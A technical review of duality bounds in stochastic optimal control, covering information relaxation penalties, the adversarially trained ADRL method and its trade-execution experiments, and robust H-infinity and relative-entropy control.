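In September 2026, Bank, Dause and colleagues extended the theory in *Duality for Stochastic Control with Non-Markovian Random Coefficients* to systems whose dynamics and costs depend on the whole history of one noise source, $W$, while a second source, $B$, also moves the state. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is then itself random, and they know of no efficient numerical scheme for it. Their controller sees the full path of $W$ in advance but not that of $B$. Subtracting a martingale built from any smooth enough random function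 $h$ gives a lower bound on cost, and the bound is exact if $h$ is the value function. If the value function is not smooth, the best bound over smooth $h$ still equals it, provided that smooth functions satisfying a one-sided version of the equation come arbitrarily close to it from below.

Bank and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require solving a control problem. It measures how far $h$ is from solving the random equation at each moment, takes the lowest value over all states, and adds these values up over time. For a given $h$, this bound is never tighter than the one with foresight, but it is also exact when $h$ is the value function. The results are theoretical, and a usable algorithm would need a way to find a good $h$.

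*Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the approach further, to controllers that cannot observe the state directly. It gives an information relaxation bound on cost and shows that a penalty built from the exact value functions again leaves no gap between the bound and the optimal cost.

### Bracketing the optimum

For any non-anticipative policy $\pi$ and any feasible penalty $z$,

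$$V^\pi\;\le\;V^*\;\le\;D(z).$$

One simulation can estimate both bounds by running the policy and solving the inner problem on the same noise paths. The difference between them, the primal-dual gap, limits how much any other policy could improve on this one.

A small gap shows that the policy and the penalty are both good, but a large gap could come from either or both. In the coin bet, suppose an agent stakes 0.5 and earns 0.1, and an adversary using $c=0.5$ gives a bound of 0.35. The true value is 0.2, so 0.1 of the 0.25 gap comes from the policy and 0.15 from the penalty. When the true value is unknown, we can't calculate this split. We can only improve the policy or the penalty and see whether the gap shrinks.

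Brown and Smith compute lower and upper bounds on the optimal annual certainty-equivalent return in a portfolio problem with transaction costs. Their generating function comes from a simpler model without transaction costs. That model alone gives an upper bound of 7.25% for the least risk-averse investor. With costs of 0.5%, the best policy they tried earned 6.57% and the penalised bound was 6.70%, so a better policy could gain at most 0.13 percentage points. With costs of 2%, the figures were 5.03% and 5.51%. The widest gap across their nine cases was 0.69 points. Solving the inner problem for 1,000 simulated paths took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer.

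Such bounds are tight mainly because of the penalty. In a study of natural gas storage that Brown and Smith review, bounds without a penalty were sometimes more than twice as large as those with one. The method is still spreading to new fields. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control of Delayed Air-Conditioning Systems* (2026) uses it to bracket the cost of running air conditioning, but treats the computed gap as a diagnostic rather than a certificate because numerical integration adds its own error.

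### One function for the policy and the penalty

An approximate value function $W$ also defines a policy that, in each state, takes the action maximising $r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}(\text{next state})]$. The recursion for the inner problem adds a correction, $J_{t+1}-W_{t+1}$, to this expression, and the controller with foresight maximises the sum. If the correction hardly depends on the action, the two controllers choose nearly the same actions and the gap is small.

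Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, turn this into a method of proof. In one problem, someone packs items of random size into a knapsack and learns each item's size only after choosing it. A simple policy ranks items by value divided by expected size. Its approximate value function also generates the penalty, and with that penalty the best packing in hindsight stays close to the simple ranking on every path, so the ranking becomes optimal as the number of items and the capacity grow. Without a penalty the argument fails, because knowing all the sizes in advance remains valuable however large the problem is. Balseiro and Brown prove similar results for scheduling jobs on parallel machines and for sequential search. These guarantees cover whole families of problems and need no simulation, but each depends on finding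 an approximate value function that suits the problem.

When no such function is obvious, one can search for it. Desai, Farias and Moallemi wrote $W$ as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as powers and products of the state variables. The penalty is linear in the weights, so the dual bound is convex in them, just as it was convex in $c$. Brown and Smith report that this method found good weights in a few seconds for high-dimensional options that the holder may exercise on any of several dates.

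### Feeding the bound back into the penalty

Chen, Ma and colleagues take a different route. Their update computes a dual bound at every state and date, and uses the result as the next generating function. They work with costs. In terms of rewards, the update is

$$(\mathcal{D}W)_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{T-1}}\Big\{\sum_{u=t}^{T-1}r_u(s_u,a_u)+R(s_T)-z_{W,t}(a,\xi)\Big\}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big],$$

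where $z_{W,t}$ contains the penalty terms from date $t$ onwards. One can start with the value function of any available policy.

From the second round on, each round gives a bound at least as tight as the one before. The reason is that the output $U=\mathcal{D}W$ always satisfies the Bellman equation with an inequality in place of the equality:

$$U_t(s)\ge\max_a\big\{r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[U_{t+1}(f_t(s,a,\xi_{t+1}))]\big\}.$$

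We use $U$ as the generating function in the recursion for $J_t$. If $J_{t+1}\le U_{t+1}$ on every path, the correction term is zero or negative, so $J_t$ is at most the right-hand side above and hence at most $U_t$. By backward induction from the horizon, the new bound never exceeds the old one.

The iteration also reaches $V^*$ exactly after at most $T+1$ rounds. The first round makes the function correct at the horizon. Once the function is correct from date $t+1$ onwards, the penalty from date $t$ is ideal, so the next round makes the function correct at date $t$ as well. Ordinary dynamic programming also solves one date per step, so the theorem does not guarantee fewer steps in the worst case. The iteration's advantages are that every round gives a valid bound if the calculations are exact, the optimisation on each path is deterministic, and different paths can run on different processors.

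The iteration can be much faster in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the controller minimises a quadratic cost. Starting from any linear policy, it needs only two rounds, whatever the horizon. The first round finds the optimal cost function up to a constant at each date. These constants cancel in the penalty, so the second round already uses the ideal penalty.

Larger problems have too many states to store the bound for each one, so Chen, Ma and colleagues sample states at each date, solve one inner problem from each, and fit a weighted sum of basis functions by regression. They draw the states from a distribution that does not depend on the current policy, because a poor policy may never visit the states that would help improve it.

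The algorithm was tested on a trade execution problem with three stocks, two signals and 20 periods. The trader may not sell, and large orders also raise prices temporarily. The trader minimises cost, so the dual values are lower bounds.

| Starting policy | Its cost | First lower bound | Final lower bound | Cost of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic rule, adjusted to avoid sales | 325.49 | 264.05 | 269.33 | 272.82 |
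| Linear programming approximation | 433.28 | 258.32 | 269.55 | 272.44 |
| One-step lookahead | 324.80 | 264.23 | 269.33 | 272.38 |
| Approximate dynamic programming | 285.55 | 262.08 | 269.56 | 272.70 |

Starting gaps of 8% to 40% shrank to between 1.1% and 1.3%, and all four runs ended with nearly the same result. The algorithm stopped after three to five rounds, although the theorem allows 21, and each round took about 24 minutes on a 32-core machine. Most of the improvement came from better policies. In the first row, the starting gap was about 61, and at least 53 of that was the starting policy's excess cost, since there is a policy that costs 272.82. The penalty built from that bad starting policy had still produced a fairly good bound.

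The algorithm was tested on an inventory problem with a delay of four periods between order and delivery, for which a brute-force search over 60,129 states in each period gave an optimal cost of 541.82. Starting from a short-sighted policy that cost 563.72, the algorithm reached 542.00, which is within sampling error of the optimum, and gave a lower bound of 539.88. Almost all of the 0.39% gap between the cost and the lower bound is therefore due to the bound being too low. This may be partly because the inner problem allowed fractional orders to save time. With a delay of ten periods, brute force is infeasible. The algorithm reduced the cost from 829.63 to 779.36, with a lower bound of 771.89.

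Regression weakens the guarantees. The error bound that Chen, Ma and colleagues prove contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the horizon, and it holds only if the number of sampled states grows faster than the sixth power of the number of basis functions. In the experiments, a slower increase was enough, from 1,000 states for 6 functions to 8,000 for 24. With too few states, the iteration diverged. The inner problems are also not convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. The published version, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), adds a check on how much this affects convergence in smooth convex problems.

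The user must also choose the basis functions by hand. For five state variables, the list already included squares, products, cubes, fourth powers and a square-root term to match the temporary price effect. ADRL, the 2025 algorithm of Chen, Liu and colleagues, keeps the same kind of penalty but uses a neural network as the generating function.

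## How the ADRL algorithm works and what its experiment found

Chen, Ma and colleagues note that researchers who compute dual bounds have mostly chosen the penalty by rule of thumb and then checked how tight the bound was. ADRL trains the penalty instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues give each date its own neural network $\rho_t(s;\phi_t)$, which maps a state to a single number, and use these networks as the generating functions. The resulting penalty $z_\phi$, where $\phi$ denotes all the networks' weights, is feasible for any $\phi$, as is every penalty built from generating functions. Even untrained networks therefore give a valid bound if the calculations are exact, and training only has to make the bound tight.

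Let $Y(\phi,a,\xi)=G(a,\xi)-z_\phi(a,\xi)$ be the agent's penalised reward on one path. ADRL looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Y(\phi,a,\xi)\Big].$$

### The training loop

The designer draws a set of noise paths and splits it into batches $K_1,\dots,K_m$. Each batch serves for one update only. Round $b$ has two stages:

1. **Action stage.** Hold the weights at $\phi^{b-1}$. On each path $\xi$ in $K_b$, solve the inner problem, which means finding the list of actions $a^b(\xi)$ that maximises $Y(\phi^{b-1},a,\xi)$.
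2. **Adversarial stage.** Estimate the gradient $g^b$ of the agent's average maximised reward with respect to the weights, and step downhill: $\phi^b=\phi^{b-1}-\gamma_b\,g^b$, where $\gamma_b$ is the step size.

After the last round, the networks define both a penalty and, as explained below, a policy.

Chen and colleagues compare this structure with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. In ADRL, however, only the adversary has networks to train. An ordinary optimisation routine finds the agent's actions anew for each path, given the full dynamics and all the noise. Training therefore minimises a single function, the dual bound, and avoids the instability of two networks that keep adjusting to each other. However, every update requires solving at least one optimisation problem over the whole horizon. Unlike in the coin bet,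 the bound is also not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may settle in a local minimum.

### Why the agent's reaction drops out of the gradient

A change in the weights affects the maximised reward in two ways. It changes the penalty on the actions the agent has chosen, and it changes which actions are best. The envelope theorem makes it unnecessary to compute the second effect, which looks hard to do because the optimiser returns only a list of actions, not how that list would respond to each of thousands of weights.

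Fix one path, let $a^*$ be the best actions at weights $\phi$, and write $M(\phi')=\max_a Y(\phi',a,\xi)$ for the maximised reward at any other weights $\phi'$. The agent could always keep playing $a^*$, so

$$M(\phi')-Y(\phi',a^*,\xi)\;\ge\;0,$$

with equality at $\phi'=\phi$. The left-hand side has its minimum there. If it is differentiable, its gradient at $\phi$ is zero, and therefore

$$\nabla M(\phi)=\nabla_\phi Y(\phi,a^*,\xi)\quad\text{with } a^* \text{ held fixed.}$$

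Informally, the reward is flat around its maximum, so a small shift in the best actions changes the reward only to second order. The argument also works when $a^*$ lies on the edge of the permitted set, because the weights do not affect which actions the agent may take.

The unpenalised reward $G$ does not contain the weights, so only the penalty contributes:

$$\nabla M(\phi)=-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\nabla_\phi\rho_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\rho_{t+1}(f_t(s_t,a^*_t,\xi'_{t+1}))\big]\Big).$$

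Averaging this over the batch gives $g^b$. Backpropagation supplies the gradients of $\rho$, and each path needs only one inner solution.

For $g^b$ to be an unbiased estimate, the gradient of the average must equal the average of the gradients. In a separate proof sketch, Chen and colleagues show that the maximised reward changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights on a bounded set of states, which allows them to swap the gradient and the average. They also assume that the inner problem has a unique solution on almost every path, since $M$ can have a kink where two solutions tie.

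A gradient descent step raises $\rho$ at the states the agent reached and lowers it, on average, at the states the same actions could have led to. If the agent reached a state only by knowing the noise, the step increases the penalty for reaching that state.

In the coin bet, take $\rho_1(s)=cs$, so that $c$ is the only weight. The penalty is $c\cdot a\cdot x$, and the gradient on one toss is $-ax$. At $c=0.5$, the agent stakes 1 on winning tosses and nothing on losing ones, so the gradient averages $-\tfrac12$ and the updates tend to raise $c$. At $c=1.5$, the agent stakes only on losing tosses, so the gradient averages $+\tfrac12$ and $c$ tends to fall. At $c=1$, the optimal value, the agent stakes 1 either way. The gradient is $-1$ after a win and $+1$ after a loss, so a single toss still moves $c$. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce this movement.

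### An estimate from two evaluations

The second estimator doesn't need a differentiable reward. It is a method of James Spall's from 1992, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The computer draws a random sign $\Delta_j=\pm1$ for every weight, moves all the weights at once by a small amount $h$ in those directions, solves the inner problem, and then does the same in the opposite directions. The estimate for weight $j$ is

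$$\frac{M(\phi+h\Delta)-M(\phi-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_j}.$$

To first order this equals

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial\phi_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\partial M}{\partial\phi_i}\,\frac{\Delta_i}{\Delta_j}.$$

The signs are independent, so the sum averages to zero and leaves the derivative we want. On any single draw, though, the sum adds noise from every other weight in the network. For convergence, $h$ must shrink towards zero, but not too fast relative to the step sizes, because dividing by a small $h$ magnifies the noise.

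SPSA needs two inner solutions per path, however many weights there are. Changing the weights one at a time would need two for every weight, and the larger networks in the experiment have more than 36,000 weights for each date. The envelope formula still looks better where it applies, because it needs half as many solutions as SPSA and avoids the noise from the other weights. Chen and colleagues do not say which estimator they used for their results.

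### From a penalty to a policy

A real trader can't use the agent's actions from training, because they depend on future prices. But the networks approximate a value function, so they also define a policy. In state $s$ at time $t$, this greedy policy takes the action that maximises $r_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[\rho_{t+1}(f_t(s,a,\xi_{t+1}))]$. Solving this one-step problem in every state would take too long, so Chen and colleagues solve it in a representative set of states, replacing the expectation with an average over a small simulation. They then use least squares to extend the result to other states.

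Training thus finds a suitable function, which Balseiro and Brown had to search for themselves for each family of problems. Chen and colleagues expect that, with enough training data, $\rho_t$ will be close to $V^*_t$, which would make the greedy policy close to optimal.

That does not quite follow, because a tight bound does not determine all of $\rho$. In the execution problem, the number of shares still to buy is known once the trader places an order. Any part of $\rho_{t+1}$ that depends only on this number equals its own average, so it cancels from the penalty and has no effect on the dual bound. The greedy policy still needs this part, because it measures the cost of leaving shares for later. In the version where the trader may sell, nothing else makes very large orders unattractive. If this part were missing and the rest of the value function were exactly right, the dual bound would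 be perfect, but the one-step cost would be linear in the order and would generally have no minimum.

The greedy policies in the experiment still did well, so something other than the training objective must have supplied the missing part, perhaps the way the hidden units mix their inputs. Even with a good bound, the policy needs to be tested, and Chen and colleagues test it by simulation.

### The trade execution experiment

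The test problem is the ten-stock execution problem introduced at the start. Prices and signals follow

$$P_t=P_{t-1}+Aa_t+BX_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad X_t=CX_{t-1}+\eta_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the list of prices, $a_t$ the orders, $X_t$ the signals, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ the noise. The matrix $A$ sets how far an order moves prices. The trader minimises the expected total payment, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t P_t^{\top}a_t\big]$, so the dual value is a lower bound and the greedy policy's simulated cost is an upper bound.

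Each network has two hidden layers of 10, 50 or 100 neurons. Its 263 inputs are the 23 state variables and products of pairs of them. Each conditional expectation in the penalty is an average over 2,000 simulated draws. Chen and colleagues solve the inner problem for a list of 200 order sizes, using sequential least squares quadratic programming. This local method improves a starting guess by solving a series of simpler quadratic problems. Every update uses a single noise path.

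In the first set of runs, the trader may also sell, and dynamic programming gives the exact optimum. With 10 neurons per layer, the gap between the greedy policy's cost and the dual value was 2.82% after 5,000 iterations. Without the exact optimum, a user could compute only this gap. An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues reports that, relative to the optimum, the dual value was 2.22% too low and the policy's cost 0.62% too high, so most of the gap came from the dual value.

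This first test is easier than one would expect from its 23 dimensions, because the network only had to learn a linear function of its inputs. The exact value function is a weighted sum of prices times remaining shares, products of remaining shares, signals times remaining shares, and products of signals. Chen and colleagues feed the network exactly these products and leave out products of two prices, which the exact solution doesn't contain either. The test shows that the training loop works, but it gives little evidence about whether the networks can discover a value function of unknown shape.

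In the second set of runs, the trader may not sell, and no closed-form solution exists. After 6,000 iterations, the gap averaged 1.85% with 50 neurons per layer and 2.86% with 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimal cost very probably lies between 607.47 and 621.08, a range of about 2.2%. They also find that this cost is higher than the optimal cost with selling allowed, as expected, since an added restriction cannot lower it.

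These lower bounds are estimated from fairly small samples. The draft describes each plotted dual value as a moving average over the previous 200 iterations, or 200 paths. The averages are free of overlearning, because the penalty on each path uses weights trained only on earlier paths, but they still have sampling error. For comparison, *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026), which trains dual bounds for problems of when to switch between operating modes, evaluates its final bounds on 1,638,400 new samples.

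### The comparison with direct training

Chen and colleagues then applied DERM, the direct method described earlier, to the problem without selling. They trained policy networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using the same 256 simulated noise paths at every iteration.

The average cost on the training paths fell throughout, and after about 2,000 iterations it dropped below ADRL's lower bound. No non-anticipative policy can have an expected cost that low, so either the 256 paths were unusually favourable or the networks had fitted their noise. The cost on new paths shows that the networks had overlearned. It fell at first, then rose, and late in training it was above ADRL's upper bound. By then the DERM policy was worse than ADRL's greedy policy.

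The comparison is weak evidence about which method produces better policies, because the two used very different amounts of data. ADRL drew a new path at every iteration and had used 6,000 by the point at which the gaps were reported, while DERM had 256. Anyone who can simulate new paths for ADRL can also simulate them for the direct method. Han and E did so in the trading test described earlier, which has the same dimensions but a somewhat different price model. They sampled 64 paths at each of 15,000 steps, close to a million in total, and came within 0.1% of the optimum. Their measure was also stricter, because their percentage is relative only to the cost in excess of what the shares would have cost without price impact, whereas Chen and colleagues divide by the total payment.

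The direct method, DERM, was also faster. It completed 5,000 iterations in about 7 minutes, or less than a tenth of a second per iteration. The ADRL run with 10 neurons and selling allowed took 191 minutes for 10,000 iterations on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, or a little over a second per iteration. A DERM iteration also processes 256 paths, while an ADRL iteration processes one, so ADRL was thousands of times slower per path.

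Most of this time probably goes into the inner problem. The optimiser must recompute the penalty for each list of orders it tries, which takes about 40,000 network evaluations (2,000 draws for each of 20 dates). It also runs its steps in sequence, and the graphics card ran at only about 10% of capacity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that direct training is far more efficient, largely because it runs in parallel, and leave combining the two methods to future work.

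### Using the bounds to decide when to stop

Chen and colleagues propose stopping direct training once the training loss lies between ADRL's lower and upper bounds. While the loss is above the upper bound, the policy is still worse than one already available. If the loss falls below the lower bound, the networks are fitting future noise. In their experiment, policies taken from training while the loss was between the bounds also did well on new paths.

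They argue that a training loss between the bounds must mean near-optimal performance on the training sample. But the rule does not guarantee good results on new paths, which are what a trader cares about. Suppose the best possible cost is 614. A policy with a true cost of 640 could fit enough noise to show a training loss of 614, and the rule would accept it. This becomes more likely with fewer training paths and a larger network.

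A simpler safeguard is to stop training when the cost on a separate set of validation paths stops falling, as Reppen and Soner did. This requires no bounds, and in the experiment it would also have detected when performance began to worsen. The bounds are still useful for checking how much better another policy could be, since the improvement can't exceed the gap between the current policy's cost on new paths and the lower bound.

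### One problem and one baseline

ADRL was tested on a single family of problems, with and without one constraint. The results show that a trained penalty can bring the two bounds within about 3% of each other in a problem with 23 state variables, and that the same networks can yield a good policy. However, price impact in these problems is linear, and the inputs suit the exact solution of the easier version. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so the difference between 1.85% and 2.86% may come from the width of the network or from chance.

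Comparing ADRL with DERM cannot show whether adversarial training beats other ways of finding a penalty, because DERM produces a policy but no bound. One alternative would be to use the exact value function for a trader who may sell, which is a known quadratic, as the generating function when selling is forbidden. This penalty needs no training, and its bound can never be worse than the optimum with selling allowed. If ADRL's bound were only slightly higher, its three hours of training would have achieved little. The iterative algorithm of Chen, Ma and colleagues, which did well on a smaller execution problem, would be another natural comparison.

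*Constrained defined-contribution pension management* (2026) addresses a related problem using a different kind of duality, and compares its dual network with two other dual methods and a direct neural network. A similarly broad test of ADRL would show how much of the benefit comes from duality and how much comes from training the penalty adversarially.

As of early December 2026, ADRL appears to have no public code and no follow-up by the same group. Laurière and Yang cite it as a min-max approach in their work of April 2026, but they train without an adversary. They also consider a separate numerical optimisation for every path computationally prohibitive. They first train an ordinary method that also estimates the gradient of the value function, then build the penalty from that gradient and compute the bound once, at the end. They use special formulas for deterministic control to speed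 up the inner problem, and their code for the bounds is public.

In one of their tests, with ten state variables and a known optimal cost of −12.38, training took 995 seconds on a laptop and computing the lower bound from 500 paths took another 152. The policy's cost was −11.78, 4.8% from the optimum, and the lower bound was −12.63, 2.0% from it. The bound was therefore closer to the optimum than the policy's cost was, even though its penalty came from an imperfect solution. It is unknown how much adversarial training would have tightened the bound, because nobody seems to have run the two approaches on the same problem.

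## The case for an adversary that disturbs the system

The bounds described so far may fail if the nominal model is wrong, which is the problem that robust control addresses. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the aim as a controller that performs acceptably for a whole family of systems under various disturbances. The designer states a set $\mathcal M$ of models that might be true and picks the policy with the best worst case:

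$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\;V^{\pi}_m .$$

One argument for this is that data rarely settle which model is right. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, surround the nominal model with others that are hard to distinguish from it with finite data. In the coin-toss bet, a stake of $a$ earns $0.2a$ on average if the coin is fair, and nothing if the chance of winning is 0.4. After 50 tosses of the 0.4 coin, the log-likelihood ratio in its favour averages only about 1, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by less than three. An agent with 50 recorded tosses therefore often can't rule out that its bet is worthless.

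Suppose the agent believes its chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The worst case for a stake of $a$ is then a gain of $0.1a$, so it should still stake 1. If the range extends down to 0.35, the worst case is a loss of $0.1a$ and it should not bet at all. The decision depends entirely on the range, which the designer has to supply.

The adversary need not exist; Hansen and colleagues use an imagined one to find out how badly a decision rule can perform when the model is inaccurate. According to Başar and Bernhard, control engineers of the 1960s mostly allowed for small changes around a nominal model or assumed Gaussian disturbances. Some already proposed minimax controllers, but the theory of dynamic games was too new to provide general methods for designing them.

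### A price on disturbance energy

H-infinity control is the best-known such method for linear systems. The adversary may add any disturbance it likes, but it pays $\gamma^2$ for each unit of the disturbance's energy, which is the sum of its squares. The smallest example has one state variable, and the controller minimises cost:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad J=\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2-\gamma^2w_t^2\big).$$

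Here $x_t$ is the deviation from a target, $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. The controller minimizes $J$ and the adversary maximizes it. Lowering the attenuation level $\gamma$ reduces the penalty on disturbances, which makes the adversary stronger.

Suppose the game is worth $Px^2$ when it starts from state $x$. Then

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\big\{x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\big\}.$$

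If $P<\gamma^2$, the adversary's best push is $w=P(x+u)/(\gamma^2-P)$. This raises the future cost, net of the adversary's payment, from $P(x+u)^2$ to $U(x+u)^2$, where $U=\gamma^2P/(\gamma^2-P)$. The controller therefore minimises $u^2+U(x+u)^2$. Solving for $u$ and substituting it back gives

$$P=1+\frac{P}{1+(1-1/\gamma^2)P},\qquad u=-(P-1)\,x.$$

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) gives the matrix version, which reduces to this equation when every matrix is the number 1. The adversary changes the policy only by increasing the penalty the controller assigns to the next state. At $\gamma^2=4$, for example, $P$ is 1.76 but the controller acts as if it were 3.14, so it corrects deviations more strongly.

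| $\gamma^2$ | $P$ | Gain, $P-1$ | Worst cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.618 | 0.618 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 2.48 |
| 2 (limit) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is the squared H-infinity norm. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, describe it as the largest total cost that disturbances with a total energy of 1 can cause when the system starts at zero. For a gain $K$ in this table, the worst disturbance is a constant $w$ applied for a long time. It holds the state at $w/K$ and the correction at $-w$, so the cost per unit of energy is $1+1/K^2$.

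The policy designed without an adversary already keeps this ratio below 4, so a designer who only wants to meet the target $\gamma^2=4$ could keep its gain of 0.618. Solving the game gives a gain of 0.758 instead, because the solution also minimises the part of the guaranteed cost that comes from the starting state. The guaranteed cost is $1.76x_0^2$ plus four times the disturbance energy with the higher gain, compared with $1.92x_0^2$ plus the same amount with the lower gain. Without any disturbance, the higher gain gives a slightly higher cost.

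With a gain of 1, the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step. The next state is then simply the latest push, and each push costs $w^2$ as a deviation and $w^2$ again as a correction, hence the ratio of 2. No policy does better. To see this, work backwards from a final date, starting with $P=1$ for the last state and applying the equation for $P$ at each earlier date. If $1<\gamma^2<2$, the values rise towards a number above 2, so at some date they pass $\gamma^2$. From then on, a bigger push always earns the adversary more than it pays, whatever the controller does. (If $\gamma^2<1$, this happens at the last date.)

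When $P<\gamma^2$, the expression in braces is convex in $u$ and concave in $w$, so it has a saddle point and the order of moves within a step doesn't matter. The order does matter below $\gamma^2=2$. If the controller sees each disturbance before responding, the same equation for $P$ holds under the weaker condition $P/(1+P)<\gamma^2$, and the controller can meet any target above 1, which halves the limit on $\gamma^2$.

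### What the inequality guarantees

Since $Px^2$ is the controller's worst case at each step, its policy satisfies $x_t^2+u_t^2+Px_{t+1}^2\le Px_t^2+\gamma^2w_t^2$ for every $w_t$. Adding these inequalities over time cancels the intermediate terms and leaves

$$\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2\big)\;\le\;P\,x_0^2+\gamma^2\sum_t w_t^2 .$$

This holds for every sequence of disturbances and involves no probabilities. The pushes may be biased, correlated over time, or dependent on the state. They can therefore stand for errors in the model itself. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1}=(1+\delta)x_t+u_t$. This is the nominal system with $w_t=\delta x_t$, so the disturbance energy is at most $\delta^2\sum(x_t^2+u_t^2)$. Substituting this into the inequality gives

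$$(1-\gamma^2\delta^2)\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2\big)\le P\,x_0^2 .$$

If $|\delta|<1/\gamma$, the total cost is finite and the state returns to zero. Cui and colleagues use the more general small-gain theorem, which covers any model error that amplifies signals by less than $1/\gamma$, including errors with their own internal dynamics.

At $\gamma^2=4$, this guarantees stability for $|\delta|$ up to 0.5. The policy tolerates any positive $\delta$ below 0.758, because $1+\delta-0.758$ then stays below 1. The guarantee is conservative because it must cover every error of the same size, and a constant error in one coefficient is a mild case.

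The guarantee is also weaker for larger disturbances. A permanent push has unlimited energy over an unlimited time, so the inequality then limits only the average cost per period. The adversary can also be implausibly strong when the state is large. In the example with $\gamma^2=4$, its best push is $0.19x$, which grows in proportion to the state, as real gusts of wind don't. Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings, in *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems*, limit the disturbance instead. The linear H-infinity controller is then optimal only in a region of starting states around zero. Outside this region the best controller is nonlinear, and for large starting states it approaches the one designed without an adversary.

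### Risk aversion and relative entropy

The same policies can come from a controller that trusts its model but dislikes variable costs. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run with Gaussian noise, and suppose the controller minimises

$$2\gamma^2\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{C}{2\gamma^2}\Big)\Big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[C]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{4\gamma^2},$$

where the approximation holds for large $\gamma$. The exponential gives very costly runs extra weight. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, showed that the optimal controllers for such criteria are the same as those from certain differential games. Cui and colleagues state the result for the long-run average in discrete time. In the scalar example with unit-variance noise, a risk-averse controller with $\gamma^2=4$ also uses a gain of 0.758, and below $\gamma^2=2$ the criterion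 is infinite under every policy. Jacobson also points out that the gain depends on the noise covariance. In ordinary linear-quadratic control it does not, so there a noisier system calls for the same policy.

Relative entropy explains the connection. If $P_0$ is the nominal distribution of the noise and $Q$ another distribution, the relative entropy $H(Q\,\|\,P_0)$ is the average under $Q$ of the log-likelihood ratio between them. A standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives

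$$2\gamma^2\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{C}{2\gamma^2}\Big)\Big]=\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-2\gamma^2H(Q\,\|\,P_0)\big\}.$$

The right-hand side describes an adversary that picks the noise distribution and is penalized for moving away from the nominal one. Shifting the mean of unit-variance Gaussian noise by $w$ produces a relative entropy of $w^2/2$, so the penalty is $\gamma^2w^2$, the same as in the H-infinity game.

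An adversary can also face a budget instead of a price. It may then choose any distribution whose relative entropy is at most $\eta$, and these distributions form an ambiguity set. Hansen and colleagues relate the two versions in continuous time, for a controller that maximises reward. If $K(\eta)$ is the value of the game with a budget and $V(\theta)$ the value with a price $\theta$ per unit of entropy, then

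$$V(\theta)=\min_{\eta\ge0}\{K(\eta)+\theta\eta\},\qquad K(\eta)=\max_{\theta\ge0}\{V(\theta)-\theta\eta\}.$$

The penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint. A designer can therefore set a budget, which is easier to interpret because it relates to how well data could distinguish the models, and then solve the penalized version of the game, which is often easier to compute.

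Hansen and colleagues also show that, when the order of moves can be swapped, the robust policy is optimal for an ordinary decision maker who fully trusts one particular pessimistic model. The designer can't simply adopt that model from the start. It depends on the controller's objective and on which errors would hurt the controller, so the designer has to solve the game to find it.

Relative entropy also excludes some errors. It is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under $P_0$. Hansen and colleagues note that in a diffusion, finite entropy means the adversary may change the drift but not the volatility. In the trader's problem, this adversary could add an unfavourable price trend but could not make prices more volatile.

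### When the worst case can be computed backwards

The scalar game has a formula for its value. Most problems don't, so the designer needs a version of dynamic programming that includes the adversary (or has to train the adversary as well as the controller). A Markov decision process describes a system by the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In a robust version, these probabilities $p$ may come from anywhere in an ambiguity set $\mathcal P(s,a)$, and the Bellman equation becomes

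$$V_t(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

*Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (Shapiro and Li, 2024) traces this approach to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

The equation lets the adversary choose separately at every date, state and action. This is correct if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the choice at one date, state and action doesn't restrict the choices at others. Many natural sets are not rectangular, because the same unknown parameter affects the system at several dates, states or actions.

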